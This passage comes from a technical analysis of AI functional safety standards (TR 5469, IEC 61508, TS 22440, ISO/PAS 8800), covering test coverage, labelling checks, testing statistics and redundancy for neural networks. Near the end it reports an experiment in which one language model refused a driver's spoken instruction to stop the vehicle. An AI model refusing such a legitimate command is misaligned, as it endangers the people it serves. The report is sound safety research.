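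The annex covers only class I elements, for which existing standards suffice, so it makes sense that many of those standards' techniques apply. But the committee went further, and several comments concern pedestrian detection and deep neural networks. These comments rely on a distinction between elements that are independent of the use case and elements that depend on it. A matrix multiplication library is independent because it does the same work in a robot, a car or a medical scanner, while a trained person detector is dependent because its parameters contain what it has learned about people.

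| Technique | Comment in Annex A, shortened |
|---|---|
| Tracing system requirements to software requirements | Applicable to independent elements; sometimes difficult for a model |
| Coding standards | Applicable to libraries; very difficult for a model |
| Static analysis | Applicable to libraries; can be more difficult for a model |
| Structural coverage | Applicable to libraries and the code describing a model, but less expressive than for ordinary code |
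| Module size limit | Count parameters, nodes, connections or layers instead of lines |
| Stateless software design | Not appropriate |
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable, with a target probability and a specified test set |
| Formal proof | Possible for parts, hardly for the whole application |

**Traceability** means recording which requirement each later piece of work serves. The comment raises the difficulty of defining every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. It cites IEC 61496, a standard for protective sensors such as light curtains, which breaks person detection into functions that developers can trace. For example, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a tolerance. This works with any sensor technology, but it specifies a measurement and not what a person looks like.

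Annex A has 14 rows on traceability, and for the other 13 the only comment is that the technique applies. These include tracing from the software requirements to the architecture, the design and the tests. If the requirements never describe a person adequately, the problem carries over into all of these later records. A team can still usefully trace "detect kneeling people" to a set of photographs and then to the test results for them, but it cannot trace the requirement to the parameters that make the network respond to kneeling people.

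**Coding standards and static analysis** are fairly easy to apply to the libraries. They are of little use for the trained model, because its parameters are numbers in a file and no coding rule can be used to check whether those numbers are good. According to the comments, some of the old rules, such as the one against dynamic objects, do not always suit modern object-oriented software either.

**Module size limits** keep each part of a program small enough for a reviewer to understand. The committee recognised that lines of code are the wrong measure for a network and suggested counting parameters, nodes, connections or layers, but it did not suggest any limits. A network small enough for a reviewer to understand in the same sense would probably be far smaller than any useful image network.

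**Stateless design** means that a program's output depends only on its current input, so engineers don't have to consider earlier inputs. Annex A gives no reason for calling this inappropriate. A network that processes each photograph separately with frozen parameters is stateless, because the same image always produces the same score, at least if the arithmetic is repeatable. The comment makes more sense for networks that carry information from one input to the next, but for the robot's person detector it looks like a mistake.

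**Probabilistic testing** has one of the more helpful comments. Under it, developers define a target probability, choose a test set for measuring the actual probability, and specify that test set systematically. The annex doesn't connect the target to a SIL. Networks also usually make some errors in testing, so more tests are needed. With no misses, 30,000 images support a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000. With one miss, they support only 1.6 in 10,000, and the team would need about 47,000 images to restore the original claim.

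**Formal proof** is difficult, according to the comment, because the executable code is large. That explanation fits neural networks poorly, since their inference code can be short. Most of the difficulty comes from the parameters and the lack of a precise property to prove. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, did not expect formal safety proofs for complex AI systems at that stage. They added that further training changes the weights and so invalidates any earlier proof. Better proof software could make large networks easier to handle, but proving that a network detects every person would still require a definition of "person".

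Several other comments are useful because they suggest measures that an experienced safety engineer might not otherwise think of. IEC 61508 recommends diverse redundancy, in which differently designed programs perform the same function. The annex extends this to the training data, since two different networks may miss the same people if both learned from the same photographs. Fault detection now includes checking whether the inputs have changed since training. For modifications, teams should decide during safety planning what might make them change the model and what they will do then.

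### One image and full code coverage

Code coverage is an example of a technique that can be used on a neural network but produces almost no information about it. A small network might have one layer of 100 units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of the pixels, then applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces the rest with zero. The program below runs the network on an image x and returns a score. Another program compares the score with a threshold to determine whether to stop the robot.

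```
for i = 1 to 100:
    s = b[i]
    for each pixel j:
        s = s + w[i][j] * x[j]
    if s > 0:
        h[i] = s
    else:
        h[i] = 0
score = c
for i = 1 to 100:
    score = score + v[i] * h[i]
return score
```

Processing one photograph runs every loop to completion. If at least one of the 100 sums is positive and at least one is not, it also executes both outcomes of the "if" statement. That single test then achieves 100% statement and branch coverage, and also MC/DC, because each decision has only one condition. Many libraries replace the "if" statement with a "maximum" instruction, leaving fewer branches to cover.

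The learned behaviour is far more varied. For any given image, each unit is either active, with a positive sum, or inactive. If A is the set of active units, the program calculates

f(x) = c + Σ v_i·(b_i + Σ w_ij·x_j),

where the outer sum includes only the units in A and the inner sum includes all pixels. Each activation pattern therefore gives a different linear formula. With 100 units there are up to 2^100 patterns, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need around 40 quadrillion years. The single photograph tested one.

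Not every network can produce all these patterns. Each unit divides the possible inputs along a flat boundary, and with only two input values, 100 such boundaries create at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions. With 100 or more input values, which even a tiny image has, all 2^100 patterns become possible. Ordinary photographs would produce only a minute fraction of them, but nobody knows in advance which ones, or whether a pattern that the test images did not produce leads to a dangerous error.

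If all the trained parameters were replaced with random numbers, the network could not detect people and would be useless for stopping a robot. Yet some of its 100 sums would almost certainly be positive and others negative, so one photograph would again achieve full coverage. The coverage report would be the same as for a good detector.

Code coverage is still useful here because a real inference program contains other branches, for example to reject an image of the wrong size or to respond when memory runs out, and leaving these untested can be dangerous. The comment in Annex A that "the expressiveness is not the same as in traditional code" is correct but considerably understates the difference. Researchers have proposed replacements such as neuron coverage, which counts how many of a network's units the tests activate. Even testing every activation pattern would not be exhaustive, because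 a vast number of images can produce the same pattern.

### When "applicable" is useful

Some assessors are stricter than TR 5469 about which of the old techniques apply. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, lists seven that are not directly applicable to typical AI models: tracing requirements to the implementation, code coverage analysis, static analysis, statement and branch testing, unit testing, module testing, and testing at internal interfaces. O'Brien assesses software for the certification company exida, so developers may well meet this view in practice. By contrast, the only comment on interface testing in Annex A of TR 5469 is that it applies.

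The two can be reconciled to some extent, because Annex A covers everything from libraries to models, while O'Brien's list covers only the model. A team can test the interface between the camera software and the network, but it can do little to test the one between the network's third and fourth layers, because nobody has specified what information should pass between them. However, the team cannot work out from a one-line comment which interface the committee had in mind.

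The random-number example suggests a way to sort the rows. If a technique gives the same result after someone replaces the trained parameters with random ones, it provides no evidence about what the network has learned. Coding standards, code coverage and worst-case running time analysis are all in this group. Configuration management would show that the parameter file had changed, but not that the network had become worse. Black-box and probabilistic tests would detect the problem almost immediately.

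The techniques in the first category are still necessary. An error in a library can make a good network dangerous, and a late answer will not stop the robot in time. But however strictly a team applies these techniques, they should not count as evidence that the network detects people. An extra column in Annex A would prevent much of the confusion by stating whether each technique provides evidence about the libraries, the trained model or the data.

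Some techniques, such as boundary value analysis, provide evidence about the model only after a lot of preparation. IEC 61508 recommends testing at and around the limits where a program's behaviour should change. If the robot must stop for anyone within two metres, testers can place a person at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres. There is no such limit between images of people and images of overalls on a hook. Salay and colleagues listed the technique as directly applicable in 2017, but the 2018 analysis adds that testers need a partial specification. The comment in Annex A's table on dynamic testing does not include this condition.

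The rows on modification have a similar problem. Annex A marks both re-verifying the changed module and re-verifying the modules affected by the change as applicable. In ordinary software, a team can do this and keep much of its earlier evidence. Retraining a network, however, may change almost every parameter, as well as the behaviour in situations that the new training data did not include. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a structurally different network even from the same data. The whole network therefore counts as the changed module, and the team has to repeat all of its tests on the model.

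The annex also contradicts itself in places. It calls dynamic analysis and testing "applicable" without qualification in the table on module testing, but potentially more difficult for trained models in the table on verification. It accepts formal methods without qualification in the table on modelling, but describes formal proof as hardly possible for the whole application. It accepts a modular approach without qualification in the architecture table, but largely excludes data-related elements in the table on detailed design. There may be good reasons for some of these differences, but the annex doesn't give them, so the 79 simple endorsements are less informative about the techniques than their number suggests.

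The missing SIL grades make this worse. Annex A calls coding standards "very difficult" for models but does not say whether an assessor should accept that as a reason for leaving them out, or what a team should do instead. It also does not suggest raising the grade of a technique that becomes more important. Probabilistic testing, for example, could reasonably have a higher grade for a network than for a program whose logic reviewers can read. A company and its assessor will have to negotiate these points for each project, and assessors will probably reach different conclusions.

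Going through a table row by row does not show which rows are missing. IEC 61508 has no row for checking image labels, finding gaps in a data set or choosing a training method, because ordinary software needs none of these. The committee put some of them under "data recording and analysis", a row about the records that a software project keeps. In Annex A this row covers the specification and management of training, validation and test data, so one row covers what may be most of the work on a neural network. An assessor who used Annex A as a checklist could spend much more time on its 14 traceability rows than on the images.

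## From wanted properties to methods: ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the planned TS 22440

TR 5469 also has a procedure for work that the older technique tables don't cover, such as collecting and labelling images. A team starts with the properties it wants a learned component to have, then identifies methods for achieving them. The committee intended the procedure for class II technology, which existing safety standards cover only in part.

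The team doesn't have to apply the procedure to the whole system. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, existing standards still cover the lower-level elements, such as machine code, so the procedure mostly concerns the model and its data.

### Three stages and five steps

The committee divided an AI system into three stages. Data acquisition covers the inputs. Knowledge induction, which includes training, turns data and human expertise into a model. Processing, which includes inference, produces the outputs. TR 5469 describes the life cycle separately from these stages, which the committee used mainly to draw attention to the data. The stages leave out feedback, for example when people in a warehouse change their routes because of how the robots move.

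For each stage, the team takes five steps, illustrated here for a network that detects people near a robot.

1. Choose the desirable properties, either case by case or from existing standards. The team might want a clear specification of what the network must detect.
2. Relate each property to topics. One topic under specification is the policy for labelling images.
3. Find methods that address each topic, such as having two people label every image.
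4. Derive acceptance criteria from the methods, possibly with a threshold. The team might accept no more than a certain rate of labelling errors.
5. Include the criteria in an overall acceptance argument, for example in an assurance case, that connects them to a general principle for accepting risk.

The committee's principles include ALARP (keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable) and GAMAB (a new system must be at least as good overall as existing ones). These principles concern harm to people. Relating them to the criteria, which concern images and labels, requires working out how many labelling errors a warehouse can tolerate before the risk to its workers becomes too high. The procedure contains no method for doing this.

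The order of the steps adds to the difficulty. Under IEC 61508, a team knows the required SIL before it picks any techniques. Here the criteria come from the methods, so a team could choose convenient methods, set criteria it expects to meet, and not ask whether those criteria are strict enough until the final argument.

### Choosing properties for a car and a warehouse robot

Annex B applies the procedure to two systems, both at usage level A1, where the AI can make automated safety decisions. One is a car, in which a mission layer plans the route and commands steering and braking, while a protection layer decides when to make a protective stop. The example covers only the camera, the neural network that interprets its images, and the monitors around them. It excludes lidar and radar, although how often the network can be allowed to miss a pedestrian depends on how often those sensors would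 detect that pedestrian. The annex names DriveNet as an example of such a network, but the paper it cites is about detecting distracted drivers.

The other system is a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Only one of its four safety functions, the protective stop, uses machine learning. A neural network turns camera images into a depth image, which records the distance to whatever is visible at each pixel. Ordinary software converts this into a 3D view, checks whether anything is too close, and stops the motor if so.

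The annex lists properties for each system, mostly as questions, and marks the stages where each one matters. In the table below, A stands for data acquisition, K for knowledge induction and P for processing.

| Property | Question, shortened | Car | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | How can the team specify a pedestrian's appearance, or what the network must do? | K, P | A, K, P |
| Domain shift | Do conditions in use differ from those in training? | K, P | K, P |
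| Robustness | Can small changes to the input alter the output? | A, P | A, P |
| Interpretability | Can people understand the design or the results? | P | K, P |
| Generalisation | Can the network interpolate across the input domain? | P | not listed |
| Diversity | Are redundant networks different enough? | A, K, P | not listed |
| Confidence | How should the team treat the network's confidence levels? | P | not listed |
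| Verifiability | How can the team assess performance, and relate it to standards for safety sensors? | not listed | K, P |
| Explainability | (no question given) | not listed | K |

Some of the differences are hard to justify. The robot will meet situations between its training examples just as the car will, yet generalisation is missing from the robot's list. Robustness has no mark at the training stage for either system, although Annex C of the same document lists adversarial training (training a network on deliberately misleading inputs) as a way to improve it. For the robot, the list of questions has "transparency" where the table has "explainability", although the main text treats these as different properties. Explainability means that people can understand the main factors behind a result, while transparency means that the people concerned can get information about how the system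 works inside.

Neither example includes the level of automation, which the main text discusses as a risk factor. The main text illustrates this risk with a car driver who hasn't noticed black ice and takes over because the automated system seems to be driving too cautiously. A team that left out a property would never look for methods to address it, and the procedure contains no check for omitted properties.

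### Labelling images for the car

Each of the two systems has 12 marked combinations of property and stage. For the car, the committee worked out one of these, specifiability during knowledge induction, and divided it into a data set specification and a labelling policy.

The data set specification states the amount and type of data, including object classes, weather, region and background, and how the team splits the data between training, validation and testing. The performance indicators are coverage and distribution. The example data set has images of different road types and weather, all taken in daytime. If the car also drives at night, the data set has a large gap. Otherwise, something has to stop the car from operating after dark, and the annex doesn't mention any such restriction.

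For labelling, the indicators are the number of people who annotate the same data and the distribution of labelling quality. In the example, annotators mark lane boundaries pixel by pixel. Two people independently annotate every image, and a third annotates a random 10%. An assessor could easily check this from the records, which makes it one of the most usable entries in TR 5469.

The third annotator's contribution is harder to judge. Suppose the team uses the same scheme to label pedestrians in 100,000 images, each showing one person, and each annotator independently overlooks 2% of them. The first two annotators would both overlook about 40 people, and the third would review about four of those images. Real errors are not independent, because a person in deep shadow is hard for everyone to see, so the first two would probably both miss more than 40 people and the third would miss some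 of them too.

The percentage is also a poor measure of how strong the check is. If a third annotator who makes no mistakes finds no shared misses in 10,000 images, the same arithmetic as for failure-free testing gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 10,000 pedestrians lack a label. In a data set of 1,000 images, 10% is only 100 images, and finding no shared misses in them supports a limit of 3 in 100. It would make more sense to require a number of images, about 300 for a limit of 1 in 100 or 3,000 for 1 in 1,000. A committee could turn these numbers into grades, but it would first need to know what labelling error rate each SIL requires. That rate may differ between training and test data, because a network can often learn well despite a few bad labels, but an unlabelled pedestrian in the test set can hide a dangerous miss by the network.

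The only methods in the table are manual curation and active learning. In manual curation, people select the images. In active learning, as researchers normally use the term, people label the images for which the network's output is uncertain. This can save a lot of work, but the network may give wrong outputs with high confidence for a kind of person missing from its training data, which a curator might notice. Active learning also selects a higher share of difficult images than occurs in normal conditions, so a team should not use it to select test data for measuring an error rate. The annex doesn't discuss when to use each method or whether a team needs both.

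The term "active learning" is also ambiguous, because Annex A uses it for a robot that keeps learning in operation. An assessor who saw it in a safety plan would have to ask which meaning the team intended.

### Testing the warehouse robot's protective stop

For the robot, the committee worked out verifiability during processing. It chose a depth network, which is easier to verify than a person detector because a team can define the correct distance at each pixel, measure it with a laser scanner, and specify how large an error it will accept.

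The worked table begins with assessing the network's performance. The team defines what counts as a correct output and which range of inputs it will evaluate, then uses performance indicators at four levels: pixel, image, sequence and data set. The annex doesn't explain the levels, but the same network can score very differently at each.

A 640 by 480 depth image has 307,200 pixels. Someone lying on the floor a few metres away might occupy 1,500 of them. A network that gets all of these wrong and the rest right is 99.5% accurate at the pixel level, but the robot keeps driving because the network has missed the person.

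**Image level.** The team can instead count the images in which the network misses an obstacle. This would catch the error above, but missing an obstacle in a single image is not necessarily dangerous. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and processing 20 images per second travels only 7.5 centimetres before the next image.

If the network misses ten images in a row, the robot loses 75 centimetres in which to stop, which could easily be too much. If the network misses one image in ten and the misses are independent, the chance of missing a given ten in a row is 1 in 10 billion. If the misses all have the same cause, such as dark trousers against a dark floor, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. The image-level score is the same in both cases, so the team has to test whole sequences.

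At the data set level, averages can hide rare situations. If 20 of 10,000 test sequences show someone lying on the floor, a network that misses all 20 can still succeed on 99.8% of the sequences.

The annex gives no target at any level, so a team that worked through its table might not realise that testing alone would be impractical. As a rough example, suppose the protective stop has to meet SIL 2, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and that someone steps in front of the robot ten times an hour. The robot may then fail to stop in at most one in 10 million of these encounters, even if nothing else in the safety function ever fails. To show this by testing, the team would need about 30 million independent encounters without a miss. No warehouse trial will be that large, so the team would need other evidence or a second sensor.

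The second topic is how the network's performance relates to existing standards for safety sensors. The annex calls for documents that trace requirements from those standards to the network.

The third is whether the verification process is accurate, and in particular whether it would catch problems that arise only when factors combine. Glare and a wet floor may each be harmless alone but together produce a false reading. With ten such factors at three settings each, changing one factor at a time takes 21 tests, while testing every combination takes 59,049. The annex recommends considering multi-dimensional testing and the statistical analysis of random tests, but does not specify how many combinations to cover.

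The last topic is when to stop testing, for which the annex lists "predetermined stopping criteria". Such criteria can help prevent a network from passing by luck after repeated attempts. Suppose a team runs 3,000 encounters, retrains the network if it misses anyone, and repeats this until a round has no misses. A network that misses 1 person in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing a round. If retraining doesn't improve it, its chance of passing at least once in 14 rounds is slightly over 50%. The team would then report 3,000 encounters without a miss. A criterion set in advance could require the team to count all the rounds or limit their number.

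Several of the other "compliance criteria" are documents or activities, such as test plans, traceability documents and process FMEA (a structured search for ways a process could go wrong). Their existence alone doesn't show that they are adequate.

### The missing grades and thresholds

Neither example completes the committee's procedure. For the car, the table has indicators and methods but no acceptance criteria. For the robot, it has compliance criteria but no threshold that a network could fail to meet. The examples also omit the safety function's integrity level, so a team with a SIL 1 function would get the same advice as one with a SIL 3 function.

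Unlike the IEC 61508 tables, Annex B also has no rule for choosing between methods. A developer could therefore claim to have followed the example by doing everything listed or only the easiest item under each topic.

These omissions also affect the AI technology class. The committee assigned both systems to class II because it could identify methods for achieving the properties. But its definition of class II requires these methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction, and nobody can tell whether they do without a threshold. Ladkin's commentary on TR 5469, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), calls the verification and validation of machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications an open question. If Ladkin is right, the committee has identified methods to try but has not shown that either system belongs in class II rather than class III.

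Footnotes to the classification table refer readers to Annex B for examples of an "appropriate set of requirements", but the annex contains useful questions and hardly any requirements. The committee did present the examples there as non-exhaustive, and it would be unfair to expect a complete safety case in five pages.

### Could Annex C of IEC 61508-3 be a model?

The second edition of IEC 61508-3 already links techniques to properties. Annex C, "Properties for software systematic capability", makes these links at three levels of rigour, R1 to R3, where R3 means systematic reasoning such as a proof. According to the contents list in IEC (2010), the main technique tables in Annex A are normative, while the detailed tables in Annex B and the properties in Annex C are informative.

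O'Reilly's *Meeting IEC 61508 Part 3*, a handbook chapter, describes Annex C as a framework for justifying techniques that are not in the standard. Such a framework would be even more useful for machine learning, where methods change much faster than committees revise their lists. If a better way of labelling images appeared next year, a developer could show that it achieves the same property with the same rigour, without waiting for a new edition.

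Assessors also took up Annex C quickly, although it contains no requirements. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, CASS (2023), has a version history that lists further work on the annex's levels of rigour in August 2010, four months after the IEC published the second edition.

To use this approach for a learned component, a committee would first need to turn the questions in TR 5469 into claims that evidence can support. "How robust is the neural network?" is a useful question during design, but it doesn't state a property that a technique could achieve at R2. The following entries illustrate what such a table could look like for the warehouse robot and are not from any standard.

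| Claim | Method | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test labels rarely omit an obstacle | Repeated labelling | A supervisor looks through some labels | A third person checks enough images to support a stated error rate | None known |
| Small changes to an image do not hide an obstacle | Robustness checks | Testers try some distortions | Errors stay below a limit for specified distortions | A proof covers every change up to a given size |
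| The robot stops for people in a new warehouse | Trial encounters | Staff walk in front of the robot | A number of independent encounters, fixed in advance, without a miss | None known |

The approach can work, but R3 is available only for the narrowest claim. A proof that a slight change in any pixel's brightness cannot change the result does not cover steam or a person in an unfamiliar posture. The other two claims concern people's judgement and places the team has not visited, neither of which has a formal description to reason from.

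The scale's advice to use the highest rigour available at SIL 4 can be too weak for neural networks. Ordinary software usually has stricter methods available to a team willing to pay for them, but for some properties of a neural network, the highest rigour available may be R2 or even R1. A developer could argue that this satisfies the scale at any SIL. A committee would therefore have to set a minimum for each level and accept that, for some claims, nobody can currently reach it.

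A table of this kind would also need numerical limits. R2 requires objective acceptance criteria, but a limit of 1 in 100 is as objective as one of 1 in 100,000. Code coverage has a natural end point at 100%, so choosing a limit was much less of a problem for the older tables. The only natural end point for an error rate is zero, which no amount of testing can demonstrate. The level of rigour would indicate how well a team has supported its claim, and a separate threshold would be needed to determine whether the claim is strong enough for the SIL.

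### The planned TS 22440 series

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can inform developers but not set requirements. Its intended successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification and can set them. The need for it was fairly clear, as *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) found limited guidance on how to specify, design and verify functionally safe AI. Apart from TR 5469, the ISO documents it listed all concerned road vehicles, which left little guidance for warehouses and factories.

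The project began as a single document. Its proposal, in BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, argued that general functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI and that this makes adoption difficult for industries. ISO/IEC deleted the single project on 6 May 2024 and registered three parts the same day.

| Part | Content | Recorded stage |
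|---|---|---|
| TS 22440-1 | Requirements | 20.00, project registered, 6 May 2024 |
| TS 22440-2 | Guidance | 20.00, project registered, 6 May 2024 |
| TS 22440-3 | Examples of application | 30.60, vote and comments on the committee draft closed, 11 April 2026 |

The date for Part 3 comes from the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. National standards bodies comment on a committee draft before the committee seeks approval to publish. ISO/IEC's entries for Parts 1 and 2 date from registration, so they don't show how far the drafting has progressed since. An undated meeting timetable from the Bureau of Indian Standards includes sessions on both parts.

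JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI, is writing the series with SC 65A, the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508. The cooperation matters because the older tables reflect decades of experience with safety assessment but little with machine learning. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 presents their collaboration as one of the project's main strengths.

The planned scope of TS 22440 is close to that of TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI that engineers use as a development tool. Development tools now include those for verifying safety functions as well as designing them. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 3*, from the German standards body DIN, adds that developers are to use TS 22440 together with the applicable functional safety standards. TS 22440 would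 therefore supplement IEC 61508 rather than replace it.

The drafts are not public, so people outside the committees cannot know whether Part 1 lists techniques, whether it grades them by SIL, or whether Part 3 supplies the thresholds that TR 5469 lacks. The published scope statements mention methods and techniques but not SILs. A scope statement would not normally go into that much detail, so the omission is not evidence either way.

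Public comments from people involved are just as sparse. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message sent to a system safety mailing list shortly before the group met in Sydney in October 2025. Kindermann wanted AI developers to learn about functional safety management, including how to manage requirements and configurations and properly prove that a concept is valid. Some people would prefer light regulation for risk reduction below SIL 1, but Kindermann was wary of developers who put data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour". Kindermann did not mention technique lists or grades in the message.

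The third edition of IEC 61508 is due in early 2027 and may rely on TS 22440 for class II technology. If it does, and Part 1 of TS 22440 is not ready by then, developers of a neural network for a safety function will have a new standard that depends on requirements they cannot yet read.

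## ISO/PAS 8800: measures for road vehicles without grades

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. Unlike TR 5469, it sets requirements. Car makers can already use it, while the committees are still drafting TS 22440. It lists many measures for learned components but does not grade them for each ASIL, whereas ISO 26262 does this for its software techniques. Developers have to argue that the measures they chose are enough.

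### Why the committee asked for an argument

ISO gives its reason for not grading the measures in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800. AI has many uses in vehicles, with different safety requirements, and the technology changes quickly. The committee concluded that it was "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It concentrated instead on principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

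An assurance argument starts with a claim, such as "the car detects stop signs reliably enough". Developers break this down into narrower claims, support the narrowest ones with evidence such as test results, and record their assumptions. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) frames this as four questions: what do I want to claim, how can I prove it, what doubts do I have, and how does the design address them? The paper recommends ISO/PAS 8800 to the aerospace, railway and nuclear industries as an interim solution, since little of it is specific to cars.

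Annex B contains an example of such an argument for supervised machine learning (training on labelled data). The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft also includes "assurance claim points", which mark where developers should separately justify their confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence.

Of the committee's two reasons, the pace of change is stronger than the variety of uses. The current IEC 61508 software tables date from 2010, and few people would want to follow advice on neural networks from that year. Variety did not prevent grading in IEC 61508, which has graded tables even though it applies to everything from chemical plants to robots.

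ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF), which deals with functional insufficiencies. The committee defined an AI model as a construct that makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) found this more helpful than the broader definitions in other standards and in the EU's AI Act, because it excludes programs that only follow predefined rules. It is also clearer than the label on the railway row. A small decision tree with fitted thresholds still counts as an AI model, but the consequence is milder because its developers have to make an argument and are not advised against using it.

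### Measures for architecture and training

Clause 10 covers the choice of technology and measures. According to Hawkins, developers must justify that the technology can meet the safety requirements. They must then define "sufficient" measures to meet those requirements and reduce the risk from the remaining errors. The measures can concern the architecture, the development process or both, and developers must argue that the chosen combination is effective.

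Requiring an argument for the combination of measures improves on the older tables, because two useful measures can fail in the same situation. A developer who ticks off rows one at a time may never notice this.

Annex G describes the measures over about 15 pages. The headings in the ISO draft give a good idea of the range.

| Subject | Measures |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Redundancy, analysis of the AI architecture |
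| Data distribution | Mitigation of inputs unlike the training data, and of changes in the inputs over time |
| Training | Hyperparameter tuning, robust learning, transfer learning, confidence calibration, checks on feature selection, monitoring of several scores, saliency maps, interpretable features, data augmentation |
| Operation | Monitoring of the environment, modification of the model |
| Intention | Alignment of the system with what people intend |
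| Vehicle computer | Optimisation of the network, knowledge distillation, analysis of differences from the development computer |

Confidence calibration adjusts a network so that, for example, detections with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. A saliency map shows which pixels influenced an output. In knowledge distillation, developers train a small network to imitate a larger one, usually because the larger one would run too slowly in the car.

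Annex G almost certainly has no table graded by ASIL. None of its headings mentions ASILs, and such a table would contradict the introduction. Papers that list methods from ISO/PAS 8800 don't report grades either. The annex is informative rather than normative, so any grades in it would only be advice.

Some of the listed measures can contribute far more to safety than others. Nearly every team tunes hyperparameters (settings such as the step size in training), because the network would otherwise perform poorly. Saliency maps help engineers investigate a network but do not change what it does. Redundancy can stop an error from reaching the brakes. The headings do not show which measures a team should consider first.

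Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, show how much redundancy can achieve. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively, from which they estimate failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

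p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to support the same estimate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which Werling and colleagues make only for a first analysis. Suppose that heavy spray, for example, blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. The failure probability then rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the estimate, and a test of 1,000 encounters has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. If a table listed "redundancy" as a technique, a system would comply whether or not its sensors failed independently. In an assurance argument, the developer has to state that they do, so a reviewer can ask for evidence.

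A simple monitor is another form of architectural protection. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a neural network estimates how much charge is left in a battery, and a monitor made of conventional software uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to dangerous overheating. Developers can build the monitor under ISO 26262 and use it to meet most of the safety requirements. But this fully protects the car only if the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure of the network. Otherwise, some safety requirements still apply to the network.

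### When the car maker did not train the model

Many of the measures assume that developers control training. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a car maker buys access to a large language model that another company trained. They focused on value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour that fits human values and the expected human intent.

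The specification suggests adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing for this purpose. Feakins and colleagues label these methods qualitative or quantitative and give no ASILs. Reward modelling uses people's judgements to train the model, so mostly the company that built the model can use it. The car maker can do value specification by writing instructions for the model. An assessor can easily confirm that the instructions exist, but has to test the model to find out whether it follows them.

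Feakins and colleagues also ran Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a driver's speech into a command for the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models, none newer than 2025. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some models answered in under a tenth of a second, but others took many seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres a second. The experiment shows that a refusal that might be harmless in a chatbot can be dangerous in a car. It was too small to show how often such failures would happen on the road, and newer models may do better.

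### Requirements for datasets

TR 5469's version of the old tables puts the management of training and test data in a single row, while ISO/PAS 8800 has about 15 pages on datasets. Clause 11 requires developers to define a life cycle that includes gathering, analysing, verifying, validating and maintaining the data. They must also identify properties of the dataset that matter for safety. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) gives representativeness, fidelity, completeness and traceability as examples.

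Dataset safety analysis takes up more pages than any other step. It identifies shortcomings in the data, their causes, and the safety requirements they could violate. For a stop-sign detector, a team might find that few images show heavy rain because the recording car drove mostly in summer. The network might miss signs in rain as a result. The team would have to specify a countermeasure, such as recording more images in winter, and trace the new dataset requirement back to the safety requirement for detecting signs.

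This order is better than the one in TR 5469, where teams derive acceptance criteria from the methods they have chosen, because here the data has to serve a safety requirement that already exists. But the requirements that Hawkins reproduces don't specify how many images of rain are enough or how many labels a team should check. O'Brien comments that it can be unclear how to meet the requirements in this clause, and advises teams to identify the factors that influence the network, make sure the training and test sets cover each factor's full range, and use the network only within those ranges.

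### Tests borrowed from ISO 26262

For verification, Clause 12 requires developers to derive test cases using "an appropriate combination" of four methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262: analysing the requirements, forming equivalence classes, testing boundary values, and guessing where errors may occur. ISO 26262 grades these methods by ASIL, so Clause 12 brings in some grading by reference, but it doesn't tell developers to follow the grades.

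The methods also change when a team applies them to a neural network. An equivalence class is a group of inputs that a program should treat alike. In ordinary code, testers can often try one or two members and reasonably assume that the rest will behave the same way, because the whole group follows the same path through the program. A network, however, may detect one stop sign in light fog and miss the next, so the team has to test a sample of the class and estimate an error rate. A note in Clause 12 that O'Brien quotes similarly says that analysing requirements for machine learning "relies on statistical tests".

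The standard also requires every test case to have a pass/fail criterion. If the safety requirement allows a detector to miss 5% of frames, a miss in a single frame cannot count as a failure. The sensible solution is to treat a set of frames as one test case and limit the share of missed frames. This avoids the problem that Salay and Czarnecki found in ISO 26262, where a team must treat every failed test as serious. Werling and colleagues make the same criticism.

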